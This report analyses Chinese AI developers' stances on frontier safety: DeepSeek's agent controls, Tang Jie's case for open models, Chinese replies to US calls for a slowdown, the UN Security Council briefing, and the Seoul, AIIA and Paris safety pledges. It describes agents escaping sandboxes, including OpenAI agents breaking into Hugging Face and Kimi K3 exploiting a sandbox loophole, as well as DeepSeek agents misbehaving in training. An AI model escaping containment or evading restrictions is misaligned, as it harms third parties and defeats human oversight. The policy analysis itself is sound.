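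Huang and colleagues describe cases of such behaviour but do not say how common it was. They measured their design's improvements in speed and memory use but did not evaluate the access controls. They say that no single mechanism can prevent all misbehaviour and that these controls are not a general defence against destructive acts.

DeepSeek's response was to expect misbehaviour, limit the damage it could do and tighten those limits as models improved, rather than give agents less to do. Agents build the environments in which other agents train, using separate accounts so that answers do not leak between them. An authorised agent can also set up subprojects and pass on part of its computing allowance, but it cannot grant permissions it lacks itself.

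The paper is therefore good evidence of what DeepSeek's engineers had seen, but much weaker evidence of Liang's own views. He is one of 130 authors, so the author list does not show which passages he wrote, and the famous word is about the company's machines rather than the public. Thorbecke is right that the company knew its agents could misbehave, but this falls well short of a founder's warning to the world.

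### Tang Jie's case for openness

*Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) summarises an internal memo, seen by Bloomberg, in which Tang Jie argues that a select few should not control frontier AI and that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers. Popa calls the benefit "safety" in one sentence and "security" in another. If Tang wrote in Chinese, the word *anquan* would cover both. The difference matters because outside experts who can study a model may well find weaknesses that attackers could use, but it is less obvious that wide access prevents accidents with a model that nobody yet fully understands.

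Openness also does not help repair faults in copies that people have already downloaded. Tang's argument is stronger as a case against concentrated power. If only a handful of companies had access to the best models, they would have an advantage over everyone else, and the public would have to trust their account of the risks.

The memo came just after Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced open models. It is unclear whether Tang had this plan in mind, but his is the only one of the four statements that bears directly on a particular rule under consideration, and it supports the case against that rule. He mentions oversight, but it is unclear what he would accept instead. He might mean scrutiny by researchers and users or supervision by the state, and only the second needs a law.

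### Warnings from outside the companies

Other people in Chinese AI have asked for much more, which can easily give readers a different impression of the industry. In September 2026 Zhang Hongjiang, a partner at the venture capital firm Source Code Capital, said that developers should put more effort into testing whether models are reliable and secure, rather than into extending what they can do. Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* calls him an insider, but he was not speaking for a developer.

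The most far-reaching proposal is in a Chinese text from an institute at Tsinghua University. The speaker recommends compulsory registration for AI systems above certain capability thresholds, including open-source copies and models derived from them. The speaker also says governments should set red lines and be able to immediately shut down any system that crosses one, along with all its copies. Such binding rules on grave dangers would be very hard to combine with open release.

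Z.ai began at Tsinghua, and the two jointly hosted a summit on frontier AI in January 2026, so a hurried reader could mistake the university's text for the company's view. The view in Tang's memo is nearly the opposite. Headlines cause similar confusion. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, December 2026) attributes a position to "leaders" in its headline and to "experts" in its summary, so someone who read only the headline might think that heads of companies or of the government had spoken.

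### When a remark is the company's position

A speaker's rank is a useful but imperfect guide to how far a statement represents the company. Xu is a chairman, and Liang and Tang founded their companies, so they can commit their companies more readily than a researcher can. Chen was junior to everyone else on the Wuzhen stage, but DeepSeek had chosen him to represent it there, so his words carry more weight than those of a colleague writing a personal blog. Liang told investors that he could push through only what his staff already agreed on. If so, even his opinion becomes DeepSeek's position only after others accept it.

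A prepared statement is usually better evidence that a company stands behind what was said than an answer given on the spot, because someone has had the chance to check it. Tang's memo is the best example among the four. Preparation does not guarantee that the speaker believes the statement, since a public text may reflect the advice of lawyers and press officers. An unscripted answer like Chen's can be more candid.

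Chen's warning about jobs is more safely described as his own opinion, voiced while he represented DeepSeek, than as the company's position. He gave it on one panel, and although newspapers repeated it, Liang did not in his talk the following May. A company tends to express its views more than once, as DeepSeek has done with its commitment to openness. Chen stated that commitment in Wuzhen, Liang explained it at length to investors, and the company kept publishing its models.

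The company's actions are the hardest evidence to fake. Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under an open licence, in line with Tang's memo, but this confirms only that the company favours openness. The reason could be that Tang believes openness is safer, or that free models attract customers.

DeepSeek's later conduct suggests more concern about loss of human control over AI than anything its founder, Liang, is known to have said. The company paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test its V4 Pro model for several dangers, including loss of control. Concordia published the results in November 2026, and *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had agreed not to review, change or block them. In December, DeepSeek issued a policy that lists loss of control among its main risks, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases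 AI Risk Management Policy*.

Liang would probably agree that a company should be judged by its conduct. In the leaked transcript, he says that a company's vision lies in what it does, not in what it says, and that nobody at DeepSeek has ever written its vision down. A critic could answer that this is convenient for DeepSeek, because outsiders can't hold it to an unwritten vision.

### What silence can show

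DeepSeek's silence about regulation means little by itself, since the company says little publicly about most things. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, notes that the company publishes no long policy recommendations and sends no executives to global summits. OODA Loop reports that Chinese AI founders in general tend to avoid the media and concentrate on their models. American executives give many more interviews, so a count of warnings from each country would partly measure how often executives speak publicly.

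Speaking also carries risks for company leaders. DeepSeek suspended its funding round just after Liang's talk leaked, and ChinaTalk reports that he was furious about the leak and delayed plans to list the company's shares. The talk was about business and competition with the United States. A founder who saw this would have good reason to say even less about a subject as sensitive as whether AI might escape control. The risk can also be political. Thorbecke wrote that Chen's warning touched on a topic that Beijing had spent years trying to bury.

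Liang didn't mention any danger to the public, even though he had nearly four hours and reason to speak freely to a private audience. He also described AI that develops its own successors and discussed what could go wrong for DeepSeek, so the omission suggests that he chose not to raise public dangers or that they didn't come to mind. Anthropic, by contrast, raised concerns about "existential" dangers with investors in the prospectus for its share offering, as Thorbecke mentions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a prospectus has to set out risks, while Liang was giving an informal talk.

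In January 2026 Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin gave keynote speeches at the Beijing summit, alongside leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) summarizes the themes as competition with the United States, open and closed models, business models and the direction of AI. The summary does not mention safety, but it is a short account of a long event, and only the full transcript could show whether any of the speakers raised the subject.

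## The argument over slowing frontier development

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on AI companies to coordinate and slow the development of frontier models so that safeguards could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported it. IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026) called this a rare agreement among fierce competitors. By early December, according to Kanchwala, Amodei and Altman had both written that their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had been a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei also proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

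Other Americans disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a slowdown, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, said on 15 September that the industry needed no new safety laws and that safety and speed did not conflict. He added that nobody in China talks about an AI apocalypse. That was an exaggeration, since an official Chinese framework released the same month covers loss of control. But the replies from China were mostly hostile to slowing down.

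### Replies from Chinese companies

Eric Xu of Huawei gave the clearest answer from a Chinese company. At Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September, a reporter asked what the company thought of the American calls. Xu replied that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they "could also feel the risks", according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026). He reasoned that American developers have far more computing power, so perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and they may perceive dangers that people in China cannot.

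Huawei itself published the exchange on 5 October, so the answer can more safely be treated as the company's position. IT之家 quotes more of it than Reuters does. Xu said that most Chinese models are open, so outsiders can follow their progress more easily. He also said that Chinese developers might come to feel as the American leaders do once they reach the same level, which leaves open the possibility that the Americans are right about what they have seen. In the Chinese text, Xu says that Chinese developers need to speed up, without the "maybe" and "may" of the Reuters version. In both versions he calls for a balance between developing AI and managing its risks.

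In the week of the conference, Huawei forecast as many as 900 billion active AI agents by 2035, and faster development would bring it more customers for its chips. But Xu said the same day that Huawei could not make enough equipment to meet domestic demand, so its need for more customers was hardly urgent. He also said that all business leaders want the two governments to stay out of the market, according to *AI危機丨華為:中國發展水平不足以遭遇類似美國前沿風險*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. That remark is weak evidence of his view on safety rules, because he had been talking about Nvidia, market share and self-sufficiency in chips.

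Xu is the only Chinese company leader whom Reuters and Thorbecke quote in reply to the Americans, so his answer should not be taken as the view of Chinese developers in general. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba may have answered elsewhere. Stan (2026) mentions in *‘Speed up their pace’* that, around the time Xu spoke, Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, directly asked Chinese labs to help pace the frontier.

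### Replies from officials, state media and advisers

The harshest official response was the foreign ministry's charge of "fearmongering". Thorbecke writes that Beijing saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. But on 15 September a ministry spokesperson also said that China takes the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI seriously and puts equal emphasis on development and security, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The ministry acknowledged that AI carries risks but rejected the American proposal to slow down.

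A September headline in the Global Times, attributed to Chinese experts, blamed a "US AI race mind-set" and "fearmongering over China" for threatening to fragment global governance. "Fearmongering" here meant Americans exaggerating the danger from China, whereas the foreign ministry had used the word for warnings about AI.

The advisers spoke later, at an AI governance forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which Kanchwala reported on 3 December. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. He said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated,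 was more cautious, warning that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

None of the three runs an AI company. Gao's committee seat gives him a way to reach policymakers, but his remarks do not bind the government or any developer.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Security Council

Two Chinese developers apparently had the chance to answer the Americans in person at a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security on September 23. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. The Council had discussed AI in 2023, but this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

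The day before, Stanciuc relayed a Reuters report, based on two sources, that DeepSeek would probably speak. One source said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other Chinese companies had received invitations, but did not expect Liang Wenfeng to attend and warned that the plans could change at the last minute. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had answered Reuters' questions.

By the morning of the meeting, Reuters' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip* (2026) named only three company speakers: Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. Xinhua's Chinese-language report afterwards listed the invited speakers as those three and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. It is very likely that no Chinese company addressed the Council, since Xinhua, China's state news agency,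 would hardly have left one out.

It is unknown whether DeepSeek and Moonshot declined, attended without speaking or submitted a text. They would not have needed to travel, since Amodei and Delangue both spoke by video. The companies may have been wary of political events abroad. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Chinese technology firms refused to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress in July, which observers took as a sign of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy. But a UN meeting is much easier for a Chinese company to take part in than a session with congressional advisers, and state media had welcomed this UN meeting. As late as the evening of 23 September in Beijing, Zhang was quoting experts who praised the Chinese companies' participation, so anyone who relies on that article could wrongly conclude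 that DeepSeek had warned the Council about AI.

The four speakers asked governments for quite different things, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) records.

| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities |
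| Dario Amodei | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; means of verifying commitments; common tests; notification of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue | Compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did; wider use of open-source AI |

None of these requests is for a general slowdown. Altman came closest when he said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe.

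Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could*). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for international cooperation and equal weight for development and security. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) contrasts American rejection of international controls with Chinese support for shared governance. On slowing development, however, the American and Chinese governments were closer to each other than either was to Anthropic.

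### Whether developers who are behind face the danger

Xu's argument depends on the premise that a developer behind the frontier does not yet face its dangers. The researcher Zilan Qian partly agrees. In an interview that Stan quotes, Qian said that people at American labs "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. But according to Thorbecke, Qian has also argued that many in the West underestimate China's progress in recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

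DeepSeek's paper on its agents shows that some of the misbehaviour that worries Americans has already appeared in Chinese models. Thorbecke adds that, according to the American firm Frontier Security, Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a cybersecurity test. Xu's defenders can answer that these failures were contained and much less serious than what OpenAI's agents did in July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that those agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which counted about 17,600 actions over five days.

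The difference in severity is real, but it gives Chinese developers little reason to feel safe. If the best open models are only about half a year behind in hacking, Chinese companies could face by the following winter a danger that American companies met in July. Chinese developers can also learn from the American incidents without repeating them. Under Xu's method, a company would discover a danger by building the model that poses it, which is especially risky if the company then publishes the weights.

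A country can also be harmed by a model it did not build. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June. A Chinese hospital or power company could suffer a similar intrusion. This objection is harder to answer than the one about DeepSeek's agents, because it does not depend on how advanced Chinese developers are.

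### Whether a slowdown would preserve the American lead

The suspicion that Americans want to slow China down has some basis. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". American chip restrictions already slow Chinese developers, and neither Amodei nor Altman can lift them.

Whether a slowdown would preserve the American lead depends on its design. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind an American one. If both halve their speed, the Chinese developer needs twelve months to reach the American's present level, and the lead remains. If only the American developer stops for three months, its lead shrinks to three months. If all developers must stop at a fixed level of capability, the Chinese developer catches up.

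Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would probably restrain the leading developers first, because it applies to the research that produces new capabilities. It might barely affect a developer that catches up by reproducing known methods. Anthropic and OpenAI also say they have already slowed down without waiting for a Chinese promise, which, if true, has given their rivals time to catch up.

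Chinese critics can reply that a rule would not stay that favourable. Once Chinese models caught up, the same limit on the pace of development would bind them too, while the United States would still have far more computing power to use within it. Chinese developers would also need to know how the limit was measured and who could inspect whom. Otherwise, they would have to trust American competitors to comply without being able to check, and the Americans would have the same problem with China.

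American companies also cite the race to explain their speed. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio complained that companies admit the risks are catastrophic and then say that competition forces them to build more powerful systems. He called the race the product of the companies' own choices and said, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." That is a fair reply to a company that could withstand a delay, but it is less convincing for a start-up that would lose its investors and customers to a rival if it slowed down.

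### Whether the callers' motives matter

Gong's reference to "vested interests" is understandable because Anthropic and OpenAI lead the market, and strict rules could protect them from cheaper competitors. Some people think the warnings are a marketing stunt. Bengio acknowledged this suspicion at the Council, but answered that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour he described. He also accused the companies of offering no convincing technical solutions and, unlike Altman and Amodei, was not defending a company's record.

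Opponents of a slowdown have commercial interests too. Nvidia and Huawei sell the equipment that faster development needs. Delangue, who warned the Council against fear-based stories about AI, runs a company that benefits from open models. Dismissing speakers because they have a commercial interest would exclude almost everyone in the industry from the argument.

Motives matter more in deciding who should write the rules. Stanciuc reports that Bengio wants governments to license frontier AI. A licence would suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers and can answer for how people use it, but open developers such as DeepSeek would find it much harder to comply with one. Chinese companies could therefore accept that the danger is real and still have good reason to distrust a particular rule.

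### Whether development brings safety

Gao argued that regulators should concentrate on making AI trustworthy instead of restraining its progress. The Hugging Face incident, the best-known AI accident of the year, is a useful example for his side. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," Delangue said. He told the Council that Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model to help contain the incident because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). No Chinese company spoke that day.

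The example is a better argument for access to existing models than for building new ones faster, because Hugging Face defended itself with a model it already had. Fewer restrictions also help attackers, who may need only one weakness while defenders have to find them all. Delangue himself saw the biggest danger in powerful AI being shared unevenly, including between attackers and defenders.

A slowdown need not stop work on safety either. Developers could use the time to improve monitoring, build stronger sandboxes and test models they already have. Gao's argument would be stronger if the important safety problems appeared only in more capable systems that nobody had built yet. That may be true of some problems, but the agents at OpenAI and DeepSeek that tried to get around restrictions had already given engineers problems to work on.

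### Whether limits should wait for evidence

Gong compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with constant innovation. He also said that people build AI and can control it, unlike a force of nature. On this view, a regulator should impose restrictions to address a specific fault once there is evidence of it, and a general slowdown would hold back harmless uses of AI along with dangerous ones.

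The comparison can also be used against his argument. Aviation authorities require the manufacturer to show that a new aircraft's design is safe before it can carry passengers, rather than waiting for a crash. A similar rule for AI would require tests before release and perhaps before training, which is close to what Altman told the Council. Xue's warning raises a further difficulty, because if developers cannot tell in advance when a model will cross a limit, they may find the evidence only after it has.

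Gong could fairly answer that the incidents of 2026 are a clearer argument for better containment and disclosure than for a slower pace. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, and a more secure test environment might have held them. His reliance on market forces is harder to defend. Customers can punish a company for an unreliable product, but the victim of an escaped agent may not be a customer of its developer.

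### Where the positions meet

Gao accepted some restrictions, but said they should target systems that could exceed their original design or independently rewrite their own goals. This comes close to Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement, a process that the Hong Kong panellists agreed the industry is already dealing with. However, an AI that builds a much more capable successor with the same goals would fall under Amodei's limit but might escape Gao's. Gao's limit would also be hard to apply, because someone would have to recognize that a system could rewrite its goals before it did so.

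Incident reporting is the more practical point of agreement. Gong wants it to be compulsory, and all four speakers at the Security Council asked for some form of it. Companies can report incidents without agreeing on how near the danger is. One that thinks the Americans exaggerate could still report when an agent attacks another firm, and the reports would supply the evidence that Gong wants. Beijing could include the requirement in the AI law it is preparing. However, a developer that releases its models openly might learn late, or never, about an accident involving a downloaded copy.

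The governments have taken a small step in this direction. Besides their dialogue on AI, Xi and Trump agreed in September on a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. Before the agreement, the talks concerned incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Reuters. An agent that corrupts files inside DeepSeek's training system would almost certainly fall below that threshold. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify, and an intrusion into a government database is harder still. Gong therefore wants the two sides to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which ones they must report.

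For companies, the effect depends on what their own governments ask of them. A developer has the logs of what its agent did, so officials can pass on only what the developer tells them or what they find out themselves. Thorbecke would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly, because a hotline is used only after something has gone wrong and governments may not answer. In 2023 Beijing declined an American call on a crisis line during the dispute over a Chinese balloon. However, a company that warns a competitor about a model's weakness can also reveal how the model works.

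In early December it was unclear whether either the dialogue or the incident mechanism was operating. Kanchwala notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng apparently held no follow-up meeting on the subject at the November APEC summit in Shenzhen.

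## Joint pledges signed by Chinese developers

Chinese developers have signed two joint pledges on AI safety. Three joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international pledge announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Most of the large developers signed a less demanding domestic pledge that December. No Chinese company signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026.

### The Seoul commitments

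The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Zhipu (Z.ai) is the only Chinese company on the list. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the pledge's creators had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and the absence of other Chinese companies did not necessarily mean they lacked interest.

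On 7 February 2025 the UK government added four signatories, bringing the total to 20. Two were Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, an open-model start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. They joined just before the next summit, which opened in Paris the following Monday (MLex, 2025). That summit was the deadline for the pledge's main task.

Each company pledged to publish a safety framework. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it had chosen them and give specific examples. It would also state what it would do if a model reached a threshold, including when it would halt development and deployment. Companies were to take advice on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. Zhipu's home government is China's, so the pledge did not oblige it to consult foreign officials.

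None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework by the deadline, though MiniMax and 01.AI had had only three days to do so. METR, an American organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of published frameworks. In early 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve, from companies including Anthropic, Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi. Those yet to publish included Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, as well as France's Mistral and the American company Inflection AI. The total was still twelve in December, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve were from the 17 signatories outside China.

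Zhipu, however, chose the answer that its framework was published and still being implemented in a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July 2025. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Zhipu (Z.ai), Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published frameworks. Zhipu may have meant another document, perhaps one it had prepared for the domestic pledge. But neither METR nor the institute counts its framework as published, so outsiders have no thresholds from it against which to judge a model.

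The Seoul pledge is better drafted than most in that anyone can check whether a company published by the deadline. Companies that missed it faced few consequences. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, still counted 20 signatories in September 2025, according to its report *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), so apparently nobody had removed those that failed to publish.

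Because Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI missed the deadline and have not set thresholds, nobody can show that they have broken the promise to halt either, whatever they release. Companies that did publish are not firmly bound, because the text lets them change their approach later as long as they publish their reasons.

### The domestic commitments

The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) published its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. CAICT, which runs the alliance's secretariat, drafted them. The 17 original signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. 01.AI, SenseTime, iFlytek, Ant Group and two state telecoms companies also signed.

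The English text in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) translates some company names literally. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Xiyu", so a reader who searches for the familiar names could wrongly conclude that neither company signed.

Moonshot, StepFun, Xiaomi and Meituan were not among the first 17 signatories. CAICT counted 22 by January 2026 but did not name the five newcomers, so any of these four may have joined since.

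AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says that the domestic commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones. They do on most subjects, but they do not match the Seoul promise to stop.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks on a model) | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Before each release or update, with priority for reasoning and for uses such as education, health care, finance and law |
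| Thresholds | Levels of severe risk that the company considers intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines that the company sets itself |
| Halting | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep risks below its thresholds | No clause |
| Transparency | A published framework and public information on how the company carries it out, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details | Disclosure of safety measures and of each model's abilities, limits and risks |
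| Security | Protection of unreleased weights against outsiders and insiders | Protection of training data, user data and infrastructure, with regular penetration tests |
| Open source | No clause | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Outside checks | An explanation of how outsiders take part, "if at all"; incentives for them to report faults | General oversight by "all stakeholders"; no outside test |
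| Responsibility | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | A named leader and a specialised team |
| Deadline | The Paris summit of February 2025 | None |

The domestic pledge is more specific than the Seoul commitments about staff, and it at least mentions open release, which matters for signatories that publish their model weights. Its testing clause is weaker, because a model can do well on questions about medicine and law and still help someone write malware.

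The risk baseline is the closest thing in the text to a threshold. In the Chinese wording, a company should set a baseline that fits actual needs, and the company decides what those needs are. The term could be read strictly, since CAICT also uses it for OpenAI's rule of deploying only models of medium risk or lower. But a signatory could just as well set its baseline for data protection. CAICT's report describes Alibaba's compliance points on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property as examples of a company's red lines, and uses OpenAI as its example for frontier risks.

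### The revision of July 2025 and the companies' disclosures

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and other Chinese research institutions released a revised version, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. According to CAICT's announcement, which the security news site Secrss (2025) republished, the revision adds a seventh commitment, to international cooperation, and adds to the sixth a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk situations.

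The new text also drops a phrase from the sixth commitment, which in 2024 told companies to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. That was the only phrase in the pledge that came close to addressing loss of control. CAICT may still have been concerned about the danger, since its report six months later discusses models that resist being shut down or deceive their testers. But the revised pledge covers less of that danger than before, and it is unclear whether the signatories have accepted the revision, because the new text doesn't list any companies.

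In the same month, 18 companies reported on how they were carrying out the original pledge. According to CAICT, they disclosed 43 practices, including the structure of their safety teams, their risk baselines, their red-teaming methods and their emergency plans. That is an average of fewer than three per company, for a pledge with six commitments. CAICT writes that practical testing can ensure such disclosures are true and effective, but describes this as future work, so in January 2026 the public record still consisted largely of companies' own reports.

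The domestic pledge clearly requires a company to test a model before every release or update. But outsiders cannot see whether it has done so, and a bad result does not have to delay the release. CAICT and its partners control the text, so no single company can rewrite it, but each can change its own baseline.

The pledge contains no penalty for breaking it, though CAICT may have some influence through its parent ministry and its work on industry standards. There is no sign that any company has lost standing with officials for ignoring the pledge.

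### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They also promised mechanisms for shutting down the models they run, including during training and internal use. That pledge is specific, but outsiders would struggle to confirm that such a mechanism exists. The text published by the Élysée lists the Seoul commitments among its foundations but sets no common risk thresholds or deadline.

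Accounts of who signed differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states and ten companies, the extra one being Sakana AI. Neither list includes a Chinese company. The Chinese and American governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

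The Chinese developers' reasons for not signing are unknown, and it is unclear whether the organisers invited them. Their preference for open weights probably doesn't explain it. Hugging Face and Mistral, which both support open models, signed, and the shutdown clause covers only operations within a developer's control. Developers that sign must acknowledge the danger of "abliteration" (altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests), but the text also says that open-weight development has benefits worth preserving.

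The Chinese government's absence may have mattered more. OpenAI and Anthropic signed without the US government, but a Chinese company might hesitate to endorse a diplomatic text that its own government had stayed out of. Still, three Chinese developers signed the Seoul commitments, which shows that Chinese companies can join a pledge sponsored by foreign governments.

Other statements from 2025 and 2026 could be mistaken for company pledges. In July 2025 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao were among those who signed a Shanghai statement calling for red lines on AI behaviour, but they signed as scientists. A year later the governments of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

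### Whether the pledges changed anything

Critics who consider the pledges empty can cite Zhipu, which had almost nine months to write the framework it promised at Seoul and missed the deadline. Signing at Seoul also did not clearly distinguish it from companies that had not signed. In the Future of Life Institute's grades for July 2026, Zhipu (Z.ai), which had signed both pledges, scored 0.88 out of 4.3. Alibaba, which had signed only the domestic one, scored 0.87, and both received a D- for their safety frameworks. Two companies are too small a sample to show much about the industry, but xAI and Mistral, which had also signed at Seoul, scored lower overall than either.

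Companies outside China have also fallen short on their pledges. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) finds that companies' implementation of their frameworks can be mixed, and the leading American signatories have since weakened their promises to pause. In mitigation for the Chinese companies it graded, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) says that self-governance is less prominent in Chinese corporate culture and that existing regulation leaves less need for it. That may explain why Alibaba never promised a framework, but not why Zhipu promised one and then failed to publish it. The existing regulation also mostly covers what chatbots tell the public.

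Defenders answer that pledges work slowly, by giving companies a reason to hire safety staff, run evaluations and write policies. The Carnegie Endowment describes voluntary commitments as a minimum that companies can agree on, but not as a replacement for regulation.

There is little evidence on staff. CAICT reports that Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to govern AI safety, but does not connect them to the pledge. It also says that in large companies, one business department usually handles AI safety and struggles to coordinate the others. In the 2025 survey, Zhipu said that information about its technical safety teams was confidential.

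The evidence is stronger for evaluations. In the same survey, Zhipu said that before releasing its latest model, it had tested versions trained specifically for dangerous tasks in at least three high-risk areas. OpenAI and xAI had not done this, although OpenAI said it used a different method suited to models whose weights stay private. The test matters more for developers that release their weights, because anyone can download and retrain them. Zhipu also reported having a written emergency plan and someone on duty around the clock. The institute's 2026 index credits Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", but gives it an F for risk assessment.

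DeepSeek has also tested its models for frontier risks, according to an unnamed source cited in Chow's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*. It did not announce the results, although the domestic pledge includes a promise to share safety research openly. By November 2026, DeepSeek had also commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which neither pledge required.

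Several companies tightened their policies at about the same time. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times article, describes new limits at MiniMax and DeepSeek and mentions reports of others at Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot. All but Moonshot were original signatories of the domestic pledge, which fits the defenders' account. But DeepSeek's new policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks and harmful manipulation, none of which the domestic pledge names. The article does not mention the pledge, and an academic it quotes calls the companies' rules "self-initiated".

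The Seoul summit may have influenced these policies indirectly. Stelling and colleagues note that legislation now uses the frameworks published after the summit as a point of reference. A Chinese developer writing a policy in 2026 had a dozen foreign examples to copy, and regulators abroad already knew what such a document should contain. The summit could have influenced DeepSeek in this way even though the company had never signed the Seoul commitments.

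CAICT could help settle whether the domestic pledge led to the 43 practices by publishing when each company introduced them. A safety team that already existed in 2023, for example, was not the result of a pledge made in December 2024.

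## Companies' own risk policies and decisions to withhold models

On 3 December 2026 two Chinese developers set limits on the release of their models. DeepSeek published a policy on when it will make the weights of models it has yet to release available for download. MiniMax launched a new model, M4, after weakening some of its hacking abilities. It postponed the release of M4's weights after seeing what the model could do.

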